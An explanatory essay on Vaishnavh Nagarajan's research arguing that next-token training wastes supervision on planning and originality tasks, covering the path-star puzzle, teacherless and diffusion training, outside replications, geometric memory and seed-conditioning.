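# Vaishnavh Nagarajan's case for training objectives beyond next-token prediction

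## Next-token prediction and what Nagarajan objects to

Most large language models learn from text and produce it by next-token prediction, where a token is a unit of text such as a word or part of a word. During training, a developer adjusts the model until it gives high probability to each token in a very large body of text, given the tokens before it. The trained model then writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Vaishnavh Nagarajan, a research scientist at Google, argues that the training method is flawed because, on some tasks that call for planning, a model can learn to predict nearly every token of the correct answers without learning how to find an answer. He and Gregor Bachmann, then a doctoral student at ETH Zürich, made this case in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). Nagarajan has since extended it from planning to originality with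 other co-authors.

### Training and generation

Take the line 14 × 14 = 196, and suppose that each digit of the answer is one token. In next-token training, which researchers also call teacher-forcing, the correct answer is part of the model's input, and the model has to predict each digit from whatever stands to its left. When it must predict the 9, it has "14 × 14 = 1" to work from. When it must predict the 6, it has "14 × 14 = 19". What the model would have written by itself makes no difference. If its best guess for the first digit was a 2, training penalises the guess and still supplies the correct 1 for the next prediction. The score that training pushes upward is a sum with one term for each digit:

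log P(1 | 14 × 14 =) + log P(9 | 14 × 14 = 1) + log P(6 | 14 × 14 = 19)

In autoregressive inference, there is no correct answer to supply, so the model picks a first digit, appends it to its input and continues from there. If it wrongly picks 2 when multiplying 14 by 14, it must then continue "14 × 14 = 2", a line that correct training examples would never have contained.

Multi-token prediction is any training objective that makes the model predict several future tokens without seeing the correct tokens in between. Bachmann and Nagarajan use a form called teacherless training, which keeps 1, 9 and 6 as the targets but replaces them in the input with uninformative dummy tokens. Nagarajan's talk slides, *Roll the dice and look before you leap*, illustrate it with 10 × 10 = 100. A diffusion language model learns to restore masked or corrupted tokens anywhere in a text, and generates text by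 refining the whole of it over several steps.

| Procedure | What the model has when it must predict the 9 |
|---|---|
| Next-token training | 14 × 14 = and the correct 1 |
| Autoregressive inference | 14 × 14 = and whatever first digit the model wrote |
| Teacherless training | 14 × 14 = and a dummy token |

### The older dispute

The usual defence of next-token prediction starts from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into a product with one factor per token:

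P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) means the probability of the third token given the first two. The rule is an identity, so a model with every factor right has the right distribution over entire texts, including texts whose authors decided the ending before writing the opening. The training score for 196 is the logarithm of such a product, so a model with the best possible average score would reproduce the distribution exactly.

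Defenders draw large conclusions from this. In *Sometimes fractal and sometimes quantum*, a talk at a workshop on the theory of deep learning, Riechers (2024) argued that a model that does well at next-token prediction can also predict the entire future as well as possible, and that it acquires an implicit picture of the world along the way. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog post that disputes the idea, says people once expected superintelligence from prediction alone. They reasoned that a model has to learn arithmetic to complete "5 + 4 =". By the same logic, typing "The solution to alignment is:" should produce a good answer to the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

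Defenders of next-token prediction also have evidence on their side. Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951 showed how much redundancy language contains, and this redundancy makes the next piece of a text predictable. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that language models already beat people at guessing the next token of web text. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that finding but answer that a model that predicts next tokens extremely well may still plan badly. They add that the models' lead may come partly from storing more facts than any one person knows.

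The best-known argument against next-token prediction is that errors compound. If a model gets each token wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent, it gets through n tokens without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to 18%, but for a 2,000-token answer it is back above 86%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the most prominent person to have pressed this argument against language models. Kääriäinen in 2006, and Ross and Bagnell in 2010, had already worked on versions of it for machines that learn by copying a sequence of expert decisions.

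The arithmetic is sound, but it counts against next-token prediction only if one wrong token ruins the answer. Many wrong tokens do no harm, and a model can sometimes correct itself a sentence later. According to Nagarajan's slides, defenders reply that the critics are using a good component badly. They argue that errors need not accumulate if the model is paired with a checker that lets it back up and try again, or is trained further with reinforcement learning (training by reward).

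In the slides he says the exchange "goes in circles due to conflated terminology". "Next-token prediction" can mean how a model generates text or how it learned, and people on both sides switch between the two meanings without saying so.

### What training teaches

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on certain tasks, next-token training does not get the chain rule's factors right in the first place. Neither the chain rule nor the compounding-error argument addresses this problem. The chain rule concerns what a model can represent, and guarantees good texts if the factors are right. The compounding-error argument starts from a model whose factors are nearly right and concerns how errors build up over a long generation.

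To extend the multiplication example, suppose the training set consists of the three-digit squares, from 10 × 10 = 100 to 31 × 31 = 961. No two of them begin with the same two digits, so a model that has "19" in its input can predict the final 6 without using 14 × 14, and it will score as well on that digit as if it had multiplied. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its questioner. Here the cue is the first two digits of the correct answer, which teacher-forcing reveals to the model.

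No such cue exists for the first digit. It is a 1 because 140 + 56 stops four short of 200, and a model has to do most of the sum to find that out before it writes anything. The final digit could have helped to teach multiplication, but once the shortcut accounts for it, it has nothing left to teach. The model must learn the hard part of the task from the first digit and whatever remains of the second. (A real model would simply memorise 22 lines, so the example shows only the logic. The authors' own test, a small route-finding puzzle in which the models they trained ended up guessing the first step, rules out memorising.)

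The chain rule therefore doesn't guarantee that training will produce a model that has learned the task. Such a model would get the best possible score, but training approaches that score through small adjustments, with the easy improvements coming first. If those use up most of what the examples could have taught, the remaining improvements may be too hard to find in any reasonable time. Riechers's claim still holds, because it is about models that do well at next-token prediction. The dispute is over whether training produces such a model on every kind of task.

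Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this argument from the one about compounding errors by describing two hypothetical models. The first has learned the cheat perfectly, so it picks its first step at random and completes the rest without error. It therefore does no worse on long answers than on short ones. The second has learned the correct plan but makes occasional errors, so it does well on short answers and badly on long ones. A checker that lets the model back up should help the second model, but Bachmann and Nagarajan hold that no repair after training will fix the first, because it never learned the plan.

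That last claim seems too strong for small problems. If one in five openings is correct and a checker can verify a finished solution, finding the correct opening takes five attempts on average. The claim is more plausible for tasks that require many such choices. With ten blind choices among five options each, and a checker that can test only the finished result, the expected number of attempts is 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

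Nagarajan and his co-author accept that a next-token predictor can represent the solution to the puzzle, and can learn it by ordinary next-token training if the answer is written in reverse, so they do not claim that such models cannot plan in principle. They also accept the argument, made by Malach and others in 2023, that next-token predictors can learn tasks of many steps when the training text spells out each step before the answer. The puzzle's training text omits those steps. One limitation they state is that nobody yet knows whether the failure also occurs in everyday text generation.

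In his undated *FAQ* on the paper, Nagarajan narrows the claim further. Some readers report that their favourite language model solved the puzzle easily, and he replies that he does not mean the result that way. He asks them to imagine a skill that current models lack, and a developer who collects many demonstrations of it and trains a model on them token by token. The paper is meant to give some insight into whether the model is sure to learn the skill. He readily agrees that other kinds of training can rescue the model, but objects that a developer may be "squandering away supervision that already exists in your data". This is a more modest claim than saying that models cannot plan, and it is harder to dismiss by pointing to a capable model, which may have needed far more data than it should have.

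Nagarajan's objection is also different from the popular dispute over whether AI is "just" a next-token predictor. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the phrase confuses levels, because at the level where it describes an AI, it also describes a human brain, which predicts its next sensation. *next token prediction is a misleading term*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the phrase describes only pre-training, the first stage in building a model. Nagarajan could accept both points. He thinks pre-training is one of the places where the waste occurs.

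### How the position developed

Bachmann and Nagarajan posted the first version of their paper on 11 March 2024. It appeared that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Nagarajan also presented the argument in an hour-long recorded lecture at the Simons Institute in 2024 and in a talk at New York University on 27 November 2024.

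The authors recommended an alternative to next-token prediction more openly as they revised the abstract, though they called their evidence "preliminary" in all three versions. In the first, whose wording the New York announcement repeats, they set out to "crystallize this intuitive concern" and offered evidence that predicting several tokens in advance could fix the failure. In the second, from July 2024, they also promised to correct popular misconceptions and to "advocate a simple multi-token objective". The July 2025 revision keeps that sentence and names the objective "teacherless training".

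*Roll the dice & look before you leap*, which Nagarajan wrote with Chen Henry Wu, Charles Ding and Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether next-token training also limits how original and varied a model's output can be. It reports that multi-token methods did comparatively well on a set of small artificial tasks. Unlike the 2024 puzzle, which has one correct answer, these tasks have many, and the researchers count how many different valid answers a model can produce. They presented the paper at ICML on 16 July 2025, where it won an Outstanding Paper award. In his slides, Nagarajan told the audience to expect no state-of-the-art results and no large study of real-world tasks. He offered the work as a simple test-bed for new ideas.

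Raghunathan developed this argument further in *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, an invited talk at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. In the abstract, Raghunathan calls standard autoregression "fundamentally myopic". The phrase blurs the 2024 paper's distinction between generating and learning, but in the next sentences Raghunathan attributes the failure to next-token learning.

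The latest paper offers evidence in favour of next-token prediction. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) returned to the route-finding puzzle in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, first posted in October 2025 and published at ICML in 2026. They had the model memorise a single large map during training, whereas in 2024 each puzzle came with its own map in the model's input. With this one change, next-token training succeeded.

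## Can next-token training teach a model to plan?

The route-finding puzzle in the 2024 paper uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The model reads the graph's edges (the links between neighbouring nodes) in random order, then the central node and a goal, which is the far end of one path. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the puzzle as a minimal lookahead task, in which the solver must work out a later token before choosing an earlier one.

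### A worked example

Suppose that node 10 is the centre and that three paths leave it:

10 → 4 → 17 → 8

10 → 22 → 6 → 13

10 → 31 → 9 → 25

The model receives these paths as a shuffled list of connections, such as 6→13, 10→31, 4→17, 10→22, 9→25, 17→8, 10→4, 22→6, 31→9, followed by a request for the path from 10 to 13. The easiest way to find the answer is to work backward from the goal. Node 13 comes after 6, which comes after 22, which comes after 10, so the first step must be to 22.

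A model in next-token training can predict most of the answer without doing this, because it sees the correct nodes up to the one it has to predict:

| Node to predict | Correct answer so far | Edges that leave the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10 | 10→31, 10→22, 10→4 |
| 6 | 10, 22 | 22→6 |
| 13 | 10, 22, 6 | 6→13 |

In the last two rows, the model can look up the only edge that leaves the previous node and copy its other end, without using the goal. This lookup is the path-star form of the Clever Hans cheat. It fails only for node 22, because three edges leave the centre. Once the model has learned the cheat, node 22 is therefore the only part of the answer from which it can still learn to search.

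### Why the first node is hard to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one useful token per example may not be enough, even with plenty of examples, because the first node depends on a whole chain of steps and the model gets no credit for having part of the chain right.

They imagine a model with a set C of simple routines, each of which takes a node and fetches another entry from the edge list. One routine fetches the preceding node, and the model has to apply it repeatedly to get from the goal back to the start. If it uses a wrong routine at any step, it ends up at an arbitrary node and its answer is almost certainly wrong. A chain with one wrong step scores as poorly as a chain with only wrong steps, so the score doesn't reflect partial progress and the model can only try one chain after another. A search of ℓ steps has |C|^ℓ possible chains. With ten routines, that is 10,000 chains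 for four steps and 10²⁰ for twenty.

The model could have learned this search in stages from the rest of the path. Node 6 is one step back from the goal and node 22 is two, so a model that had to find each of them from the goal could learn to take one step back and then repeat it. With the cheat, the model can predict both nodes without working back from the goal, so it doesn't need to learn this.

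Proposition 3 of the paper generalises the claim to tasks that require a chain of ℓ routines from a set C, where changing any one routine completely changes each of the first k tokens of the answer. Learning such a task from those k tokens alone takes time of order at least |C|^ℓ. According to the paper, the bound fails if earlier training has taught the model the search step by step, if the paths are very short, or if the graph is so small that the model can memorise solutions for every ordering of the edges. It also fails if the model is biased towards using the same routine at every step, since it then has only about |C| possibilities to try.

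That last exception matters because the path-star task uses the same routine at every step. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this and say they have no formal proof of their overall argument. The proposition makes the failure plausible, but the evidence that it happens comes from experiments.

### The 2024 experiments

The authors trained three models. They trained GPT-Mini, a small transformer (the design behind most language models), from scratch. GPT-2 large was a bigger transformer that OpenAI had already trained on web text. They included Mamba, which has a recurrent design, to check that transformers were not the cause of the failure. For each shape of graph, they generated 200,000 examples with node names drawn from 100 numbers, and they tested the models on new graphs of the same shape.

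With d paths to choose from, all three models found the right one about 1/d of the time, as they would by guessing. They scored between 48.5% and 49.8% on graphs with two paths of five nodes (counting the centre), and between 8.1% and 10.3% on graphs with ten paths. The models had learned their training examples perfectly, except on graphs with twenty paths, where they struggled to do so. The researchers trained the models that took less compute for up to 500 passes through the data, in case the skill appeared late.

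The smallest graphs have eight edges, which can appear in 40,320 orders, so 200,000 examples would have covered nearly every order. A model could in principle have memorised, for each order, where to look, but none did.

To see whether the models were using the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first step. In the example above, this could mean giving the model "10, 31" when the goal is 13. The models followed that path to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, again except with twenty paths. A model that could plan might do the same if forced onto the wrong path, so this result is informative only alongside the models' failure on the first node. The two results together fit the predicted pattern well. Compounding errors did not cause the failure, since GPT-Mini rarely made a mistake once it had the correct first step, even on paths as long as 40 nodes.

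The authors then removed the cheat by switching to teacherless training. If □ stands for a dummy token, the score that training pushes upward in the example is

log P(22 | graph, □) + log P(6 | graph, □, □) + log P(13 | graph, □, □, □)

where "graph" includes the request for a path from 10 to 13. The model can no longer find 6 by looking up the edge that leaves 22, because it doesn't see 22. It has to work from the goal. It also gets dummy tokens when it generates an answer, so it must have the whole path worked out internally before it writes the first node. Monea, Joulin and Grave had proposed the method in 2023 as a way to make generation faster.

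Another experiment kept next-token training but reversed the answer, so the model had to write 13, 6, 22, 10. Every node has only one predecessor, so the one-edge lookup that was a cheat in the forward direction was a correct solution here. The table shows GPT-2 large's accuracy in each experiment, including one in which it had to predict only the first node.

| Graph | Next-token | Teacherless | Reversed answer | First node only |
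|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 50.4% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 18.9% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 10.4% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 4.5% |

The last column shows that the first node is hard to learn by itself. The cheat harms training by leaving the model with nothing but that node to learn from. When teacherless training worked, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as the theory predicts. But the results were erratic. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graphs this way and Mamba solved none, in most cases because the models could not fit even the training data. Training on reversed answers worked in almost every case, but whoever reverses the answers already knows that the path is easier to find backwards from the goal,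 which the model was supposed to discover itself.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. In their example, a hero's friend turns against him and later proves to have been a double agent. An author has to think of the secret before writing the betrayal. During training, a model receives the betrayal and the confession before it has to predict the resolution, so it can learn to complete the story without learning to set it up. They conjecture that such a model would produce arbitrary twists and then force explanations onto them. They did not test this and say it would be hard to test.

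### Is the puzzle too special?

Nagarajan's *FAQ* addresses three common objections. The first is that existing language models solve the puzzle. On this point, the 2024 paper allows that a model may have learned path-finding elsewhere. Its experiments included no model larger than GPT-2 large.

A second objection is that the graph is too unusual to support any conclusions about language. Nagarajan agrees in large part. He writes that the total failure requires paths that do not branch, and language does branch. In a story, the events so far narrow down what comes next but rarely settle it, so a model can't predict the rest of the plot by lookup alone. He gives two reasons the failure still matters. Developers also use next-token training outside language, for instance on proteins, and a model that eventually recovers from the cheat may still have wasted data and computing power on it. He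 supports the second point with a test from the 2024 paper in which GPT-Mini learned to add three-digit numbers. It needed fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training, though slightly more than when it wrote the digits in reverse. This is decent evidence of waste, but it comes from one small model and one kind of sum.

The third objection is that all the paths in a training set have the same length, and that mixing lengths would fix the problem. Nagarajan answers, "In that case, we expect the model to solve the problem!" Short paths would teach the model a single backward step, and longer ones would teach it to repeat that step. He maintains his point about wasted supervision, but the concession is larger than he makes it sound. Ordinary text probably already supplies easy cases, because it contains dependencies of many lengths.

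Frydenlund (2024), at the University of Toronto, published the most thorough outside examination of the puzzle, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, which tested whether the way the puzzle is posed makes it hard. Frydenlund used small models, two million examples and paths of five nodes, and ran each experiment 11 times, counting a run as a success if the model reached 95% accuracy. The experiments reproduced the original failure, as no run succeeded with two to five paths, or when the model had to predict only the first node.

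Frydenlund then kept each path's edges together in order and put the request before the graph, and every run succeeded. Frydenlund later pointed out that a model can find the first node in this format by counting back a fixed number of places from the goal, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. When the edges were shuffled again, putting the request first made no difference.

An encoder-decoder model, which can process the whole graph before it writes from left to right, gave a more telling result. Frydenlund trained it on the same graph with different goals, to make clear that the answer depends on the goal. In the best case, with three paths, five of the 11 runs succeeded under ordinary next-token training, with the edges shuffled and the cheat still available. No run succeeded with five paths. Most language models are decoder-only, meaning that each token can draw only on the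 tokens before it. Models of this kind never learned the shuffled version. Frydenlund proved that such a model can represent a solution, so the obstacle lies in learning it. But part of that obstacle seems to come from the model's design, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan had attributed it to the training objective alone.

A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got decoder-only models to learn the task. The models saw up to 100 million freshly generated examples, with five runs per experiment. Without further changes they still failed, even on a graph of nine nodes. Several changes then worked on small graphs:

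- hiding or replacing some of the correct answer tokens in the model's input
- training on branching trees and testing on path-star graphs
- letting the request name any node on the path, so that some searches are short
- mixing graphs of different sizes, as the FAQ had suggested

The last two changes leave the cheat fully available, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that these changes all give the model smaller versions of the same search to practise on. In the worked example, finding the path from 10 to 6 takes one fewer backward step than finding the path from 10 to 13. On this account, the model fails at the original puzzle because the puzzle's design removes all such practice, and Frydenlund calls the claim against next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

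Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle is about planning. In one experiment, models first had to list the starting node of each path together with its end. They could identify the starting nodes, but usually could not follow a path from one end to the other, even though this involves no choice. Only four of 80 runs learned the task. The hard part seems to be following a chain of links internally. Any planner needs to do this, but it is a narrower skill than planning.

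These results refute the strong claim that next-token training cannot teach a decoder-only model this task. They do less to weaken the claim about waste, because none of the changes kept working as the graphs grew. On graphs with three paths, the best mixture of hiding and replacing tokens succeeded in four of five runs when the paths had nine nodes and in none when they had twelve. A multi-token method, which trains the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path in order, worked on longer paths than any other method. It succeeded in all five runs with twelve nodes and in none with fifteen. Five runs is few, and the ranking method also taught the model to prefer nodes on the right path to all others. Still, the comparison favours Nagarajan's view that a model learns more from the same examples when its training objective covers tokens further ahead.

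Despite their different conclusions, both sides hold that a model needs help with the intermediate steps and doesn't get it from the original puzzle. Nagarajan blames the objective for discarding the help contained in the later nodes, whereas Frydenlund blames the data for providing it only in a form that the model can bypass. Next-token training may be good enough if a developer can add easier examples, as Frydenlund proposes. A developer who has only finished solutions of one fixed difficulty has more reason to change the objective.

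### When the model has memorised the graph

Nagarajan's later work limits the argument in a different way. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had the model store one enormous path-star graph in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, instead of reading a new graph in each example. In some training examples the model received a node and had to give a neighbour, and in others it received the end of a path and had to give the whole path from the centre. The researchers used three quarters of the paths for the second task and tested the model on the rest, whose edges it had seen only one at a time.

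Next-token training succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. With 10,000 paths to choose from, a random guess would be right 0.01% of the time, while the best models reached 100% accuracy. Both transformers and Mamba achieved this.

The 2024 argument has two stages, and the researchers tested which one failed. The model may have learned the cheat slowly, which would have given it time to learn the backward search from the later nodes. It would then have learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as it does in teacherless training, but it learned them in no particular order. The other possibility was that the first node was no longer hard to learn. To check, the researchers removed the later nodes from training, leaving only the single edges and the first step of each path. The model still predicted the first step on unseen paths, with accuracy as high as 100%. The argument therefore fails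 at its second stage. The cheat may still prevent the model from learning the search from the later nodes, but the model doesn't need those nodes to predict the first step.

The researchers explain this by how the model stores the graph. Models are usually thought to use associative memory, a lookup table of which nodes are neighbours. With such a table, getting from the end of a path to its beginning takes one lookup per step, and the exponential search returns. The researchers found that the model instead used what they call geometric memory. It represents each node by a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space, and training had moved nodes on the same path close together. The model can then choose the first step with a single comparison instead of a search of many steps, by picking the neighbour of the centre that lies nearest to the goal. When the researchers froze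 the positions so that training could not change them, the models failed.

The geometric arrangement appeared even when the model trained only on single edges, with no paths to find. Nobody fully understands why. Ease of learning doesn't explain it, because on tiny graphs the model learned a lookup table in two training steps but took about 100 to learn the geometric arrangement.

Geometric memory probably can't help a model solve the original puzzle, because the node names change with every example. A position that suits node 22 in one graph is useless in the next, so the model would have to build a new map while reading. The 2024 argument therefore still applies to unfamiliar problems in a model's input, but it doesn't reliably predict what a model can do with facts it has learned over long training.

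The new result also has limits. On the large graphs, the researchers had to supply every edge in both directions, so the model had seen each backward step as a separate fact. They also note that the evidence for this kind of silent reasoning comes from artificial tasks, and that results in natural language have been mixed so far.

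## Does next-token training limit originality and diversity?

Unlike the path-star puzzle, many requests to a language model have thousands of good answers. Someone who asks for an exam problem about Pythagoras's theorem wants one that makes sense, doesn't repeat a problem from the training data and differs from the one the model wrote last time.

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) expected the 2024 argument to apply to such requests too, because people who write this kind of text often decide the ending first. One joke in Nagarajan's conference slides has a scarecrow win an award for being "outstanding in his field". Its writer had to find a phrase that links scarecrows to awards before writing the question.

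### Four tasks and a score

The researchers took two kinds of creativity from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and reduced each to two graph tasks. Combinational creativity links familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as puns and analogies do. Exploratory creativity produces new patterns within fixed rules, as puzzle design does. They left out Boden's third kind, transformative creativity.

The combinational tasks require the model to recall a graph that appeared only in pieces during training. In sibling discovery, each parent node has many children, and a valid output names two children and then the parent they share. In the scarecrow joke, the scarecrow and the award are the children and the phrase is the parent. In triangle discovery, the graph has 999 nodes, and a valid output is three nodes that all link to one another. One third of the training examples are triangles and the rest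 are single links, so the model can learn the whole graph without training on every triangle.

The exploratory tasks involve no stored graph, and the model writes a list of links in shuffled order. In circle construction, the links must form a single closed loop. For example, the list 7→2, 4→9, 2→4, 9→7 is valid because it describes the loop 7→2→4→9→7. In line construction, the links must form a single line with two ends. The real lists use nine nodes each. A list that only renames the nodes of an earlier one counts as a repeat, because the researchers wanted new ways of shuffling the links.

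They call their score algorithmic creativity. If T is the set of outputs and S is the training set, then

algorithmic creativity = (number of different outputs in T that are valid and not in S) / (number of outputs in T)

In an example from the paper, a model produces eight outputs for sibling discovery. Three are invalid and two repeat training examples. Of the other three, two are identical and count once, so the model scores 2/8, or 25%.

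### Why next-token training might need more data

The standard version of sibling discovery has m = 5 parents with n = 500 children each. A model that selects the parent first only has to learn which children belong to each parent. It then picks two of that parent's children independently and outputs the parent after them. There are m·n = 2,500 parent-child links, and Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a model can learn to generate this way from on the order of 2,500 examples.

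In next-token training, the model is given both children before it has to predict the parent. It can therefore use a Clever Hans cheat, looking up the parent they share, and has no need to plan the parent in advance. Without that plan, it has to predict the second child directly from the first. There are m·n² = 1,250,000 ordered pairs of children with the same parent, and the researchers argue that the model would need on the order of that many examples, 500 times as many as with a plan.

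Gemma 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, was trained on 50,000 examples. Each link between a parent and a child appears about 40 times on average in these examples, but the examples cover at most 4% of the pairs. This would be plenty of data for a model that plans the parent, but far too little for one that learns pair by pair.

This claim is weaker than the one about the path-star puzzle, on which the models failed outright. The researchers claim only that models learn these tasks inefficiently with next-token training, and they expect the disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan goes further than the paper in the abstract of the 2026 talk, stating that next-token learning "fails to plan" in these tasks.

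Even the weaker claim assumes that the model learns every pair separately, which is where the figure of m·n² comes from. But in learning the cheat, the model also learns which parent each child has, and it could use that to get from the first child to the parent and then to another child. It might also store siblings close together, much as the models of Noroozizadeh and colleagues did with nodes on the same path. The figure is therefore a worst case, and only experiments can show how badly next-token training does in practice.

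### What the experiments found

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on each task, once with next-token training alone and once with a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. Both versions then generated text one token at a time from their own output, so the comparison is cleaner than the one in 2024, when the teacherless models also received dummy tokens during generation. Averaged over four runs, the model trained on the mixture scored higher on all four tasks, and nearly five times as high on the two discovery tasks. It also copied much less from the training data. The researchers had chosen a learning rate that favoured next-token training, and when they varied this and other settings, the mixture still did better in most cases. Most of the exceptions were on the line construction task.

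Small models gained little or nothing from teacherless training. This fits the 2024 results, in which such models often could not learn the objective at all. The researchers then tried SEDD, a diffusion language model, as a multi-token method better suited to small models. They compared a 90-million-parameter SEDD with an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on next-token prediction. The version of SEDD they used learns from masked tokens and generates an output by starting with every token masked and filling them in over 128 steps. The researchers used the same learning rate and batch size for both models and trained each until its creativity score levelled off.

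The diffusion model SEDD scored up to five times as high as GPT-2, and the paper calls diffusion "consistently better". However, the slides Nagarajan presented at ICML make an exception for sibling discovery, which "appears too easy". The advantage therefore covers three of the four tasks, and the exception is the task for which the researchers worked out the sample counts. It is also odd that sibling discovery was too easy for a small GPT-2 when next-token training did so badly on it with the much larger Gemma. A larger model may memorise faster, but the paper doesn't settle whether that explains the difference. The diffusion result is harder to interpret than the Gemma result because SEDD differs from GPT-2 in how it generates text as well as in how it learns.

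GPT-2's results on sibling discovery suggest that next-token training harms originality more than diversity. Throughout training, the next-token model produced a wider range of valid outputs than the teacherless one. But more and more of them were copies, so its creativity score peaked after about 10,000 steps and then fell, and the teacherless model overtook it at 20,000. When each model was at its best point, the teacherless one was ahead on both diversity and originality.

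### Would a different token order help?

Models trained on next-token prediction solved the path-star puzzle when Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answer. Some defenders of next-token training conclude that the method is sound and that only the left-to-right order causes the failure. Results on the sibling discovery task give this view some support, because next-token training did better when the parent came first.

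Next-token training with the parent first still fell far short of teacherless training on the original order, and teacherless training with the parent first did best. This counts against the reordering defence, but it also complicates the researchers' explanation. With the parent first, a next-token model can no longer use the cheat and should need only about m·n examples. If it still lags far behind, the cheat explains only part of the gap.

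Nagarajan and colleagues designed the other three tasks so that reordering could not help. No corner of a triangle comes before the others, and the links of a circle or line are already in random order. In his longer talk, Nagarajan compares this with research, where rearranging a paper's words would reveal nothing about how its authors arrived at the idea.

That is a good reply to anyone who proposes a better fixed order, but it doesn't show that the tasks require planning. A model could write a valid circle one link at a time, without planning the whole loop in advance, by carefully checking that no node gets a second link in or out, that the loop doesn't close early and that no tenth node appears. This may partly explain why line construction, which allows the same approach, was the most favorable of the four tasks to next-token training.

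### Adding randomness to the input

The paper's second proposal is seed-conditioning, a different way to get varied outputs from a model. Developers usually rely on temperature sampling, in which the model draws each token at random and a higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that this is wasteful, because the model has to work out many possible ideas at once to give the first token of each a suitable probability. They instead put a random string, such as ten capital letters, before each training example and gave the model a new one each time it generated an output.

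With seeds, the models produced varied and original outputs even under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Without a seed, greedy decoding gives the same output every time. Seeded greedy decoding scored about as well as temperature sampling, and in some settings seeded models scored highest. Longer seeds worked better. Seeds made the outputs more diverse but did little to reduce copying, so they address a different problem from teacherless training.

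The seeds also helped to rule out the explanation that teacherless training gets its results simply by making memorising harder. When the researchers gave a teacherless model the seeds from its training, it reproduced the matching examples perfectly, so it had memorised them. It still produced new outputs for new seeds.

Part of the advantage over temperature sampling came from a software setting in the GPT-2 experiments, top-K sampling with K = 50, which limited the model to the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Sibling discovery has 2,500 possible first children, so a model without a seed always chose from the same 50, while a new seed could bring in a different 50. Vansh Bansal, who independently reproduced the GPT-2 experiments, helped the researchers find this. On the two discovery tasks, GPT-2 benefits from seeds only when top-K sampling is on. This explanation doesn't cover the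 construction tasks, which have fewer than 50 possible tokens, or Gemma, for which the researchers did not use top-K sampling.

The Gemma comparison has a different weakness, because the baseline without seeds seems to have failed for some reason other than the sampling method. It scored almost nothing even with temperature sampling, because it kept producing the same output. A model that had learned sibling discovery properly would spread its first choice over 2,500 children.

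Nobody knows why seed-conditioning works. Older image generators such as GANs (generative adversarial networks) also start from random noise, but they learn during training which noise should lead to which output. Here the researchers paired seeds and examples arbitrarily, which Nagarajan says in the talk "sounds like a terrible idea". The researchers speculate that a seed lets the model commit to one idea early, or coordinate several random choices that depend on one another. Seeds did not help the diffusion model, and they require special training, which temperature sampling does not.

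### Evidence from outside the four tasks

The researchers' test on ordinary language gave weak results. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes to summarise news articles, generated five summaries of each article and measured how much the summaries overlapped. On XSUM, a set of very short summaries, the larger models produced slightly more diverse summaries with teacherless training than next-token models of equal quality, but the smaller models did not. Results on a second set of articles were mixed. Teacherless training consistently improved summary quality. Seeds made no difference to diversity. Summarising leaves little room for originality, so this is a poor test of the claim, but it is the only one in the paper that uses real text.

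Nagarajan and colleagues say that their tasks capture only a few of the skills that creativity requires. The new outputs follow the same pattern as the training examples, whereas much human creativity breaks with what came before. Even the better methods scored poorly on some of the tasks. The researchers argue that simple tasks are still useful because a method that fails on them will also fail on harder ones. The work on geometric memory gives a reason to doubt this, because next-token training succeeded on far larger path-star graphs once the model had memorised them.

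Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, independently used all four tasks, without seeds. They gave each transformer a small extra module that approximates the main model's predictions with much less computation. During generation, they shifted the model's choices towards or away from the module's simpler predictions. On the discovery tasks, shifting towards the simpler predictions raised the creativity score by reducing copying. On the construction tasks, where copying was rarely a problem, shifting away from the simpler predictions produced more valid outputs. On every task, the best combination of shift and temperature beat the best temperature alone.

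These results support the finding that copying is the main problem in the discovery tasks. They also show that a developer can get more original outputs from a trained model by changing only how it generates them. On the construction tasks, the outputs were consistently varied without any seeds, so the unseeded Gemma's collapse is not typical. But Herrmann and colleagues did not compare next-token with multi-token training, so they did not test the paper's main claim.

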